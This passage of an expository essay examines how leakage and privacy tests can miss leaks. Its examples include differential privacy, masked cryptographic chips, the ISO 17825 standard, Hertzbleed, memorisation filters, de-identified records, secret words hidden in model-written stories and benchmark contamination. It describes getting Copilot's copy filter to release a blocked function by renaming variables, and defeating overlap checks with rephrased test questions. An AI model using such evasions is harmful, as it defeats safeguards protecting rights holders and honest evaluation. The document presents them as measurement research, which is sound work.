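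The researchers then compared the five methods with DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on an update and adds noise. They tuned DP-SGD for accuracy rather than for a meaningful privacy guarantee. One version reached 91% accuracy with an ε above 100 million, far too high to guarantee anything useful, yet the methods among the five with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Another version was tuned to at least 88% accuracy and had an ε above 3,000. HAMP, the most private of the five, leaked ten times as much as this version and was slightly less accurate.

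This result is a good reason to include DP-SGD in any comparison. But at these settings, the evidence for DP-SGD is also that an attack failed. The researchers used LiRA because they knew of no better attack on the finished model, and someone may find one. A proven upper bound on leakage would hold against a better attack too, but at an ε of 3,000 the bound is too loose to help.

Later work has found similar gaps. Politis and Pappas cite a 2026 experiment in which Smith, Torp and Breuer attacked models trained on photographs of faces. Adapting the attack raised the measured leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. At the low end, the original test was nearly adequate, but the tester could not have known this without trying the adapted attack.

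### Broken tests and broken defences

Positive controls can help distinguish a weak attack from a small leak. Politis and Pappas applied this idea to their own research programme on split learning, in which a client and a remote server each run part of a language model. The client keeps the raw text and sends the server only the numbers produced by the model's early layers, called activations. During training, the client also returns gradients, which show how the server's outputs should change.

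In their preprint, a probe qualifies only if it detects a known leak and finds almost nothing when the labels are shuffled. Qualification covers one kind of secret, one channel and one family of defences, so a probe that works on gradients might not work on activations. The researchers then assign each privacy claim to one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example from their programme |
|---|---|---|
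| Breach | A qualified probe exceeds a threshold set in advance | Gradients reveal which rows of a batch are real |
| Non-detection | A qualified attack stays below its threshold, for the stated data and effort | Probes of the activations alone find little |
| Undetermined | Controls fail or coverage is missing | Probes for some secrets never qualify |
| Invalid | An error disconnects the score from the claim | A probe meant to recover the current token is scored on the next one |
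| Out of scope | The claim concerns an observer or system that nobody tested | A near-zero MINE reading serves as a ceiling on the leak |

One of their campaigns compared 19 configurations and required 24 probes, covering three kinds of secret, four channels and two families of defences. Only four probes qualified, but they found breaches in 13 configurations. Whether the other six were private remained undetermined, and the researchers rejected them because the model performed too poorly or gained too little from the server.

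The 20 unqualified probes do not cast doubt on the 13 breaches, since repairing the probes could only add breaches. But they would have prevented any configuration from passing, because a low score from a probe that cannot detect a known leak is not evidence of privacy.

A later pilot tested seven configurations with rebuilt probes. One probe estimated how much punctuation a passage contained, and where it qualified, its score was about 40 times its limit of 0.02. The probe had passed its controls, so a faulty probe is an unlikely explanation for the excess. In three configurations, some of the shuffled-label controls fell outside their permitted range, so under the campaign's rules the overall result was undetermined. That label doesn't show that a different qualified probe had already found a breach in all seven configurations.

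The researchers selected these cases after they knew the results, and the campaigns shared code and data, so the counts cannot show how often privacy tests fail elsewhere. They also planned to confirm the results of the 19-configuration campaign with eight training runs per candidate, but never did.

Their clearest case is an experiment they first reported in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026). The client mixed decoy rows into each batch to keep the server from telling which rows came from real text. The privacy test had a positive control, a shuffled-label control and a threshold set in advance. The activations passed this test in every run that returned gradients and kept the model's quality acceptable.

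But the client's training loss excluded the decoys, so the decoys' gradients were exactly zero. A server that looked for the zeros could pick out the real rows in all 4,096 batches of each of the nine runs. Identifying the real rows does not by itself reveal their words, and a probe that tried to recover the words beat a constant guess by only 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points. The same runs failed the privacy check once the researchers included the gradients in it.

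The first result was still correct for an observer who sees only activations. An attack that works for one observer also works for any observer who sees more, who can ignore the extra information and run the same attack. But a failed attack does not show that better-informed observers would also fail, because they may have a better attack.

Limiting the size of each gradient row and adding noise closed this leak but slightly reduced model quality. In three further runs, attempts to separate real rows from decoys did no better than chance. Politis and Pappas do not call the system safe, because they did not test five other classes of attack, including those that combine observations from many training steps.

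## Leaks moved to a part of the signal the test does not examine

The split-training test missed a leak because it left out the gradients. A test can also miss a leak if it records the right signal but examines only one property of it. For a small enough circuit on a cryptographic chip, a tester can calculate exactly what such a test misses.

### Testing a chip's average power

A chip uses power when its bits switch, so its power consumption can depend on the data it is handling, including the key. An attacker can record the power consumption during many encryptions and use these recordings, called traces, to work out the key.

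The usual test for such leaks is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2011) proposed in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*. Instead of trying every known attack, the tester compares two sets of traces. In one version, the chip encrypts the same message every time for set A and varied messages for set B, always with the same key. In another, the tester, who knows the key, sorts traces by the value of one bit inside the calculation. For each moment in the trace, the tester then calculates Welch's t-statistic:

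t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A / n_A + variance of B / n_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of traces, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance difference between the two means. The chip fails if t is above 4.5 at the same moment in two independent experiments, or below −4.5 in both. If nothing leaks, the chance that t crosses the threshold at any one moment is about seven in a million.

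Goodwill and colleagues tried the test on three devices running the AES cipher. An unprotected smart card failed within four minutes of recording, and its t-statistic reached 74.9. A circuit protected by masking passed after three hours and 216,000 traces, and its t-statistic never exceeded 3.94.

### A masked bit that always passes

Masking splits a secret into random shares. To store a secret bit s, the chip picks a random bit r and stores r and s XOR r, where XOR gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the value of s. Suppose the chip's power consumption is the sum of the two shares, plus noise.

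If s is 0, the shares are equal, so their sum is 0 or 2 with equal probability. If s is 1, exactly one share is 1, so the sum is always 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so a t-test comparing average power has no difference to detect. Apart from rare false alarms, the chip passes no matter how many traces are collected.

But without noise, a single trace reveals the secret. A reading of 1 means s is 1, and a reading of 0 or 2 means s is 0. The mutual information is 1 bit and the guessing probability is 1, the worst possible values for a one-bit secret.

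The difference is in the variance, which is 1 when s is 0 and 0 when s is 1. The tester can find it by subtracting the average from every reading, squaring the results and running the same t-test on the squares. Engineers call a leak in the average first-order and a leak in the variance second-order. Goodwill and colleagues allow for this kind of preprocessing and recommend their basic AES test only for moderate security against first-order attacks.

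*POLARIS* (2025), which presents a method for reducing power leaks, describes a chip with a t-statistic within ±4.5 as protected with 99.999% confidence. But that percentage is the chance that a leak-free chip will stay within the threshold at one moment, so it doesn't measure how likely a passing chip is to be leak-free. The masked bit passes just as reliably, even though it leaks everything.

A test that also checks the variance can still miss the leak if the designer uses three shares. The sum is then 0 or 2 when s is 0, and 1 or 3 when s is 1, so without noise one trace still reveals s. Both cases have an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, and differ only in which way the distribution is skewed.

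A tester could instead compare the entire distributions. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) proposes doing this with the Anderson-Darling test for chips that run neural networks, and reports that TVLA is the only established leakage test in use for them. Such a test would detect either of the masked bits above. But if the chip handles r first and s XOR r a moment later, the power at each moment has the same distribution whatever s is. The tester has to combine the two readings to learn whether the shares match. A trace with 13,000 readings contains about 84 million pairs, and if the chip handles three shares at three different times, the tester has to search triples.

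### When moving the leak helps

Masking can still protect the device, because noise hides a difference in variance much better than a difference in averages. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Without masking, the power is s plus noise, so the averages of the two sets differ by 1 and each set has variance σ². By Welch's formula, t then reaches 4.5 at about 40σ² traces per set.

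With two shares, the tester works with squared deviations. Their averages also differ by 1, but the squares are much noisier, with a variance of 2σ⁴ when s is 1 and 2σ⁴ + 4σ² when s is 0. The same formula gives 81(σ⁴ + σ²) traces per set. The number of traces therefore grows roughly as σ² without masking and as σ⁴ with it.

| Noise, σ | Traces per set, unmasked | Traces per set, masked | Increase |
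|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41 | 162 | 4 times |
| 10 | 4,050 | 818,100 | 202 times |
| 100 | 405,000 | 8.1 billion | 20,002 times |

At σ = 0.1, masking does not help, because an attacker can read the bit from one trace with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error whether or not the chip is masked. The first-order test detects no leakage from the masked chip at any noise level, so a designer who looks only at that result cannot tell whether masking has made the attack 20,000 times harder or no harder.

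These figures are for one test, and a better attack might need fewer traces. Security proofs for masking bound what any attacker can learn, under stated conditions. Chari and colleagues gave an early proof in 1999 for masking combined with noise. *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks* (Prouff and Rivain, 2013) extended the approach to complete block ciphers, such as AES, and proved that adding shares can make the information leaked by one encryption negligible.

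Their proof assumes that every elementary calculation leaks only a noisy function of its own input. The designer must be able to set the noise level, which may need to rise in proportion to the number of shares. The proof also requires a component that replaces the random masks with fresh ones and leaks nothing. Later proofs removed the need for this component but had other weaknesses. Masure and Standaert (2023) describe the main proofs as complementary, with each one's weaknesses fixed in at least one of the others.

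Real chips can break the independence condition. Suppose a chip writes s XOR r into the register that held r, and its power consumption depends on how many bits flip. The register's bit flips exactly when s is 1, so the average power reveals the secret again. A faulty random number generator can also leak the secret. If r is 1 in 60% of runs, the two shares add up to 1.2 on average when s is 0 and to 1 when s is 1.

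The basic t-test can detect both faults, so it is useful for checking whether a masked chip works as designed. But *Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (2021) notes that a pass means only that the tester found no first-order leak with a given number of measurements.

### The ISO standard

TVLA became an international standard in 2016 as ISO/IEC 17825. Laboratories use it to test cryptographic modules for the top two of four security levels. *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (Whitnall and Oswald, 2019) found that the standard was likely to fail devices that don't leak and could also pass leaky ones.

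The false failures came from a change to the threshold. Goodwill and colleagues' value of 4.5 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.00001 for each test, but the standard allowed 0.05. A trace contains hundreds or thousands of points, and each one can produce a false alarm. Even if two experiments must agree, a leak-free device with a 600-point trace would fail more than half the time. Whitnall and Oswald concluded that nearly every device would fail if laboratories followed the standard exactly.

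Evaluators can also raise the false alarm rate by checking results while they are still collecting traces. *The Price of Peeking* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) assigned random labels to recorded traces, so any detection was a false alarm. With the 4.5 threshold and no confirming experiment, repeated checks gave false alarms in 2.7% to 12.9% of trials, compared with 0% to 4.7% for one check at the end.

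The standard could miss leaks for two reasons. The first was sample size, which it set at 10,000 traces for level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. Whitnall and Oswald attacked three real AES devices and found exploitable differences as small as about 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small at a single moment takes about 32,000 traces, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false positive and a 5% chance of a false negative. Level 3 uses far fewer traces than that, but a device that leaks at many moments gives the tester more chances to detect a leak. In an example with 30 leaky moments, the level 3 test found at least one of them 93% of the time.

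Heavily protected devices can leak far less. Whitnall and Oswald cite successful attacks on masked hardware that used up to 500 million traces, and suggest that evaluators also consider differences of 0.001 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take almost 52 million traces.

The second reason was that the standard required only tests of the average, at one moment at a time. More traces cannot fix this, and Whitnall and Oswald warn that the differences produced by masking in parallel, as in the two-share example, "will remain completely undetected". They recommend that evaluators report the size of leak a test could have found, the test's error rates and the gaps in its coverage. They also warn against judging how hard an attack would be by the number of traces needed to detect a leak, since an attacker who knows what to look for may need far fewer.

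The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024). Its foreword lists the main changes as updated test methods, numbered requirements, and a new introduction about the level of security to expect. The introduction describes the assurance as low to medium. It states that the tests do not account for countermeasures such as random masking, and that attackers with more resources may still break a device that has passed.

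The scope is still first-order attacks, and laboratories do not have to test for higher-order power attacks. For timing, however, they must compare variances as well as averages, because ISO/IEC considers higher-order timing attacks a practical threat. Laboratories could easily calculate the equivalent check for power from the traces they already collect. At high noise levels the check would need many more traces, which conflicts with the standard's aim of keeping costs moderate, but even a modest sample would expose a masked chip with too little noise.

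Other rules in the 2024 edition let leaks go unmeasured. The result is a pass if the laboratory cannot measure a side channel and explains why. It is also a pass if the test cannot continue because the device limits how many times the laboratory can repeat an operation. This rule is easier to defend, since the same limit may stop an attacker, but such a pass is not equivalent to a clean result on 100,000 traces. The tests cover only cryptographic operations, so they also exclude emissions from keys moving between parts of the chip.

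The standard may also affect certification in North America. FIPS 140-3 is the main security standard for cryptographic modules in the United States and Canada, and Saarinen, of the security company PQShield, expects it to use the ISO 17825 methods at levels 3 and 4. In January 2025, the US standards institute, NIST, was still developing its own list of approved tests, which Schaffer drafted in 2021 as *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics*.

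### Timing leaks from the processor's clock

Hertzbleed, an attack published in 2022, exploits a leak not covered by the model programmers had used to judge their code safe. To prevent timing attacks, cryptographic programmers write constant-time code, in which the secret does not affect which instructions the processor runs or which memory addresses it uses. They also avoid instructions that take more clock cycles for some values than for others. The total number of cycles should then not depend on the secret, and a test can confirm this by counting cycles.

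An observer on the network measures seconds, though, and the length of a cycle can change. Many modern processors lower their clock frequency when they approach a power or temperature limit. Power consumption depends on the data, so the frequency can too. Suppose a long calculation takes 3 billion cycles with either of two keys. If the processor runs at 3 GHz with one key and 2.99 GHz with the other, the running times differ by about 3 milliseconds. The code still passes the cycle test, but the observer may be able to tell the keys apart.

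Hertzbleed turns a power leak into a timing leak. Power attacks had generally required a probe on or near the device, so server operators might reasonably have ignored them. Frequency changes may let an attacker exploit differences in power consumption by timing the server's replies from a distance.

Evaluators can look for this leak with existing statistical tests if they also measure the clock. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes using TVLA's t-test to look for leaks from frequency throttling in AES code that uses the processor's built-in encryption instructions.

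## Filters that match words while the meaning gets through

The masked chip passed its test because the tester compared only average power. Tests on text often have a similar gap. A tester who counts exact matches measures only the wording, but a system can word the same meaning in many ways, and readers still get that meaning.

### Blocking exact copies

Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes reproduce them, including personal details and copyrighted passages. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a filter that blocks exact copies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the next token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data, MemFree blocks it and the model picks another. To save memory, the researchers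 stored only sequences that appeared at least ten times, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. The filter's design guarantees that the number of exact copies of those sequences is zero.

The researchers gave GPT-Neo, a family of open models, 50 tokens from a training passage and let it write the next 50. MemFree made the continuations much less similar to the originals, but some were still close copies. The models misspelled a word, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", then carried on with the memorised text. Text passes the filter if one token in every ten is different, so a 50-token continuation can still match the original in 45 places.

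Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions sharing about 150 characters with public code. With the filter on, Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake. When Ippolito and colleagues gave the variables French names or put a comment mark before each line, Copilot wrote out the whole function. Even without these changes to the prompt, Copilot produced near-copies that passed the filter because they had small errors or different capitalization.

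When the researchers counted near-copies as memorised text, they found up to twice as much memorisation in unfiltered models. They caution that their similarity threshold probably includes some outputs that a person would not call copies and misses some that a person would.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely a model is to produce a near-copy, defined as a continuation at most five token edits away from the original. The probability of an exact copy is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but there are too many near-copies to calculate each one's probability this way. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over a trillion ways to change just two tokens out of 50. The researchers therefore keep only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then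 add up the probabilities of those that end as near-copies. The total is a lower bound, since the search may miss some near-copies.

In a test of Meta's Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, there were 1,606 passages for which the probability of an exact copy was below one in a thousand but near-copies exceeded that threshold, with an average probability of 8.6%. For 1,289 of these passages, an exact copy was impossible because the settings let the model choose only among its 40 most likely tokens at each step. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of producing a version that differed only in the spacing around a dash. The 7B version had only 76 such passages, so on this book an exact-match score was less reliable for the larger model.

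A developer could widen the filter to catch near-copies, but it would then also catch coincidental matches. Cooper and colleagues checked for these using Wikipedia articles written after their model's training data ended, and found almost none. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) requires this kind of control, and treats a copy as evidence of memorisation only if the model is more likely to produce it than comparable text from outside the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) instead counts only near-copies so long that coincidence is implausible.

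### Removing identifiers from records

Organisations often remove names, addresses and other identifiers from medical notes or customer conversations before sharing them, but the remaining details can still identify people. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an adversary could still learn from the remaining text.

The adversary knows three facts about a person, worded differently from the record. For example, a note that the lungs showed no significant abnormalities becomes a remark that a thorough examination found no notable issues. The adversary searches the released records by meaning and picks the one that matches the most facts. A language model then compares that record with the person's original, claim by claim, and grades each claim on a three-point scale from identical to unsupported. The average grade gives a privacy score between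 0 and 1. Subtracting that score from one gives the share of the information that the adversary can still infer.

For comparison, the researchers calculated a conventional privacy score using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. They used ROUGE-L both to find the matching record and to compare that record with the original. The table gives results for patient profiles from US medical licensing questions. The last column shows how accurately a language model answers the exam questions when it reads the sanitised profiles.

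| Treatment | Word-overlap privacy score | Meaning-based privacy score | Information still inferable | Exam accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.71 | 0.15 | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing identifiers | 0.73 | 0.26 | 74% | 67% |
| Language model sanitises and paraphrases | 0.83 | 0.33 | 67% | 67% |
| Detector finds and generalises personal details | 0.81 | 0.55 | 45% | 62% |
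| Synthetic profiles | 0.76 | 0.52 | 48% | 61% |
| Synthetic profiles with differential privacy, ε = 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 10% | 42% |

The Azure tool removed only about an eighth of what the adversary could infer. Its meaning-based score was the same on a set of real conversations with ChatGPT as on the exam questions, even though the exam questions may contain few names to remove.

Xin and colleagues emphasise that the word-overlap scores are higher than the meaning-based ones, but the two scales have different baselines, which weakens the comparison. Word overlap gives unaltered records a privacy score of 0.71, probably because matching the reworded facts by their words often finds the wrong record.

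The ranking of the treatments is better evidence. Paraphrasing and differential privacy have almost the same word-overlap score, 0.83 and 0.84, but the adversary can infer 67% of the information after paraphrasing and 10% after differential privacy. A developer who used word overlap to choose between paraphrasing and the detector would pick paraphrasing and expose about 50% more information.

The percentages are average grades, so a score of 74% does not mean the adversary recovers exactly 74% of the facts. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages are also lower bounds on the leak.

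The differential privacy result is also not as good as it appears. With the differentially private profiles, the model answered fewer exam questions correctly than the 44% it got right with no profile. The synthetic text was private largely because it no longer described the patient. At ε = 1,024, the privacy guarantee is negligible, so the 10% is evidence only about this attack.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no sanitising tool can justify a claim of privacy for free text, because whether a sentence is private depends on its context. The paper says removing identifiers does reduce the risk, but by an unknown amount.

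### Secret words in stories

Patient records contain many facts, so it is hard to say exactly what leaked. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, used a much simpler secret, a single word such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice". They gave a language model the word and told it not to mention it, refer to it or hint at it, then asked for a short story of five to eight paragraphs. They used 15 words and seven models from six companies.

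No story contained its secret word, so every model would have passed a word-match test. But when the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and when it was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a stringed instrument and its bow.

Holtzman and West measured the leak in two ways. In the free-guessing test, a model read the story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word. It succeeded in 45 of 210 trials across the seven models. In the two-choice test, the guesser read two stories with different secrets and decided which one went with a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time. Unless stated otherwise, the same model wrote the stories and guessed.

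Holtzman and West tested all 105 pairs of the fifteen stories with both secret words. They presented each pair in both orders because some models tended to choose whichever story came first, which brought the total to 420 trials per model. Llama 4 was right in 79.3% of them, and four other models scored between 64% and 78%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly below 50%.

But these trials are not independent. Each story appears in 56 of them, so one unusually revealing or misleading story can change the total considerably. The reported significance levels assume 420 separate observations, so they overstate the evidence. GPT-5.4's 41.9% could easily be chance. The main finding is better supported, since Llama 4, Opus, Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.2 also scored between 60% and 78% on two other lists of words.

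The measured leak also depended on the guesser. DeepSeek matched its own stories correctly 78% of the time, while Opus matched the same stories correctly 87% of the time. A developer who tested DeepSeek's stories with only DeepSeek as the guesser would have underestimated the leak.

### Hiding the secret more carefully

Holtzman and West then strengthened the instruction, telling the models to write about something completely unrelated and to avoid any theme, image or word that a reader could associate with the secret. Free guessing now succeeded in only 2 of 210 trials. In the two-choice test, every model except DeepSeek fell well below 50%.

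The models had overcompensated. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over 90 miles an hour. A guesser looking for patience will probably choose the other story and get the answer wrong.

For Llama 4, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 26.7%, an excellent result under a gate that only requires a low score. An adversary who knows about the hiding instruction can reverse every answer and be right 73.3% of the time, which reduces the improvement from 53 points to six. Swapping every answer in the coin survey failed to protect anyone for the same reason.

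The same comparison can be made in bits. Treat the guesser's answer as a channel that carries one bit, namely which of the two stories has the secret, and assume that it is right with probability a whichever story that is. The information in the answer is:

I = 1 − a · log₂(1/a) − (1 − a) · log₂(1/(1 − a))

Replacing a with 1 − a leaves the result unchanged. For Llama 4, the information falls from about 0.26 to 0.16 bits, a reduction of less than 40%. Applying the formula to all seven models gives:

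| Model | Accuracy, told not to reveal | Information, bits | Accuracy, told to hide | Information, bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 0.26 | 26.7% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.23 | 47.5% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 26.0% | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.06 | 30.3% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
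| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.02 | 8.8% | 0.57 |

By this measure, the stronger instruction increased the leak for four of the seven models. GPT-5.4 has the lowest accuracy in the table and would do best at a gate based on accuracy, but reversing its answers gives 91.2%, the highest accuracy of any model. The exact figures are uncertain because there are so few stories. Only DeepSeek's result looks like real protection, and a better guesser might still detect a leak there.

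The hiding instruction protected the secret against an adversary who had to name it. Knowing that a story avoids patience rules out very little if the secret could be any word in the language. That knowledge is more useful when the adversary already has a short list. Holtzman and West give the example of a financial assistant told not to mention that its company is short of money. A reader who already suspects this has only two possibilities to choose between.

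The adversary also has to know that the answers need reversing. Holtzman and West told the guesser to look for topics the writer seemed to have avoided. Opus then scored 59.5% on its own stories, less than the 75% that reversing its original answers would have given, and Llama 4 stayed below chance at 38.8%.

Sonnet's stories show how an adversary could learn a model's habits. When told to hide its secret, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whether the secret was "violin" or "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read a few of its other stories could take the missing lighthouse as a clue to the secret.

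### Jokes and decoys

Short jokes showed no detectable leak, and the models' scores on the two-choice test ranged from 46% to 55%. This was mostly because the models repeated the same few jokes. Opus told a joke about scientists not trusting atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and one about a library for the other four.

The jokes may still carry some information. If Opus always told the library joke for the same four of the 15 words, anyone who knew this could narrow the secret to those four on hearing it. The choice of joke would then reveal about 0.84 bits on average. But the choice may equally have been random, and one joke per secret is too few to tell.

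Text length was not the only factor. Jokes with a long set-up leaked about as much as stories for Sonnet and DeepSeek. Five-paragraph essays, which are nearly as long as the stories, gave results close to chance for every model tested except Llama 4. Holtzman and West suggest that the essay's rigid structure leaves the model fewer free choices for the secret to influence.

Another prompt asked the model to focus on a decoy word instead of the secret, and to mention neither. For Llama 4, guessers' accuracy on the secret fell to 51%, while they identified the decoy 71% of the time. For Opus and DeepSeek, accuracy on the secret fell by 16 to 19 points. Sonnet showed no such redirection.

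Near-chance accuracy on the real secret is better than accuracy far below chance, because an adversary gains nothing by reversing near-chance answers. But in this experiment, each secret always had the same decoy, so an adversary with the list of pairings could identify the decoy and look up the secret. Choosing the decoy at random would prevent this, although Holtzman and West did not test it.

The secrets were single words in creative writing, and a business report may offer fewer opportunities to leak. But larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, while one with 70 billion scored 84%, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem.

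### Test questions in training data

Word matching is also the usual way to check whether a language model was trained on the questions used to test it. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and a high score means little if the questions were in the training data. In leakage terms, the test is the secret and the model is the observer. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test, and searched GPT-4's for matching runs of 50 characters.

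Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that reworded test questions easily pass overlap filters. They had a language model rephrase each question, ran an overlap check and repeated the process until the question passed. In a maths problem about ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". Training on the reworded questions raised Llama 2 13B's score from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems. On HumanEval, a programming test, CodeLlama 13B's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%.

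These results show that training data can pass an overlap check even when it contains every test question in reworded form. The models trained on little except those reworded questions, so their gains don't measure how much accidental contamination matters.

Developers still use word-matching checks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of the training data for eight-word sequences from 208 benchmarks. In the most contaminated part of the data, the search flagged 0.026% of documents. The report acknowledges that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, so the true rate could be much higher.

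Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such questions in the published training data of Olmo 3. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% from the first stage. For each test question, they found the training items closest in meaning and had a language model judge whether learning to solve each one would be enough to solve the question. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces.

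The researchers ran published overlap checks on these duplicates. The best single check removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the checks together removed 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Olmo's developers had already run their own overlap check, which probably removed some of the easiest matches, but the published checks still missed most of the duplicates that remained.

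Spiesberger and colleagues describe their estimates of how many questions have duplicates as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false positives raise the estimates. On a sample the researchers labelled by hand, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, it would almost always accept at least one of 100 unrelated items as a duplicate. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. The MBPP result is fairly safe because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, but the 76% for CodeForces is less certain.

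The researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both those questions and the other half. But on a set of logic puzzles, training on reworded versions barely helped, and one kind of rewording lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

They also estimated how common duplicates are in real training data, and added reworded MuSR questions to ordinary data at that rate. Models trained on this mix were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the questions without duplicates than models trained without the additions. For Olmo 3, part of this difference came from a decline in the uncontaminated model. If the effect is general, deleting the contaminated questions from a benchmark will not correct the score, because scores on the remaining questions rise too.

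A search by meaning would find more of these duplicates than a search by words. It would still miss some of what training data can pass on, because models can acquire traits from filtered data that has no visible connection to those traits.

Whether all of this counts as contamination is also debatable. A student who practises on similar problems has not cheated. Training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program than learning a test. For MuSR, the score on a related benchmark did not improve, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that benchmark from the start. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each benchmark alongside a related one on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on only one of them would suggest that the model has learned the test.

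## What selection and training do to the link between score and leak

Choosing among finished systems is easier to analyse than the other ways to lower a leakage score, because it doesn't change how much each candidate leaks.

### Picking the lowest of 100 scores

Suppose a team builds 100 versions of a system and releases the one with the lowest score. Each score is the true leak plus an error. Leaks and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the leaks have a standard deviation of 1 unit.

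If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The lowest of 100 normal draws is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest score is about 3.5 units below the mean. Differences in the leak account for half the variance in the scores, and therefore for half of this gap. The leak behind the lowest score is about 1.8 units below average, and error accounts for the rest.

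If the errors are three times as spread out as the leaks, the variance of the scores is 1 + 9 = 10, and the winning score is about 7.9 units better than average. Only a tenth of that improvement, or 0.8 units, comes from a smaller leak. The real improvement is therefore smaller than with the less noisy test, even though the score improved more.

In general, the real share of the improvement is:

Var(leak) / (Var(leak) + Var(error))

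For the twenty generators with identical leaks described earlier, this share is zero. If the errors come from sampling, the team can correct for them by running the attack on the winner again with fresh data. That won't help if the attack misses the same thing every time.

The leak still falls in both examples, and it keeps falling slowly as the team adds candidates. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner's score is 3.85 standard deviations below the mean instead of 2.51. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case, in which the goal keeps improving but the measure becomes less and less informative among the top candidates. With equal spreads, the correlation between score and leak is 0.71 over all candidates but only 0.30 among the lowest-scoring 1%. A team comparing its finalists might conclude that the score was useless,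 even though it helped find them.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, but a real test can fail outright. Suppose the attack crashes on 1% of candidates, regardless of their leaks, and a crash gives the lowest possible score. With leaks and ordinary errors equally spread, the results are:

| Candidates | Chance of at least one crash | Average reduction in the leak |
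|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10% | 0.98 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

With 1,000 candidates, the team almost certainly releases a system whose test crashed, which is no better than picking one at random.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved a similar result for errors with a power-law tail, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The measure is the true goal plus an independent error. In leakage terms, the goal is a small leak, and a positive error makes a system look safer than it is. When the goal has a fixed upper limit, selecting more strictly on the measure at first yields candidates that meet the goal better, then worse, until they do no better on average than unselected candidates.

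When errors in the leakage score follow a power law, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among systems that pass a strict gate. A leaky system needs a larger error than a safe one to pass, and the larger the error a system needs, the further it tends to overshoot the gate. The leakier systems that pass therefore have better scores, on average, than the safer ones. When the errors have an exponential tail, the expected overshoot is the same for both, so stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm.

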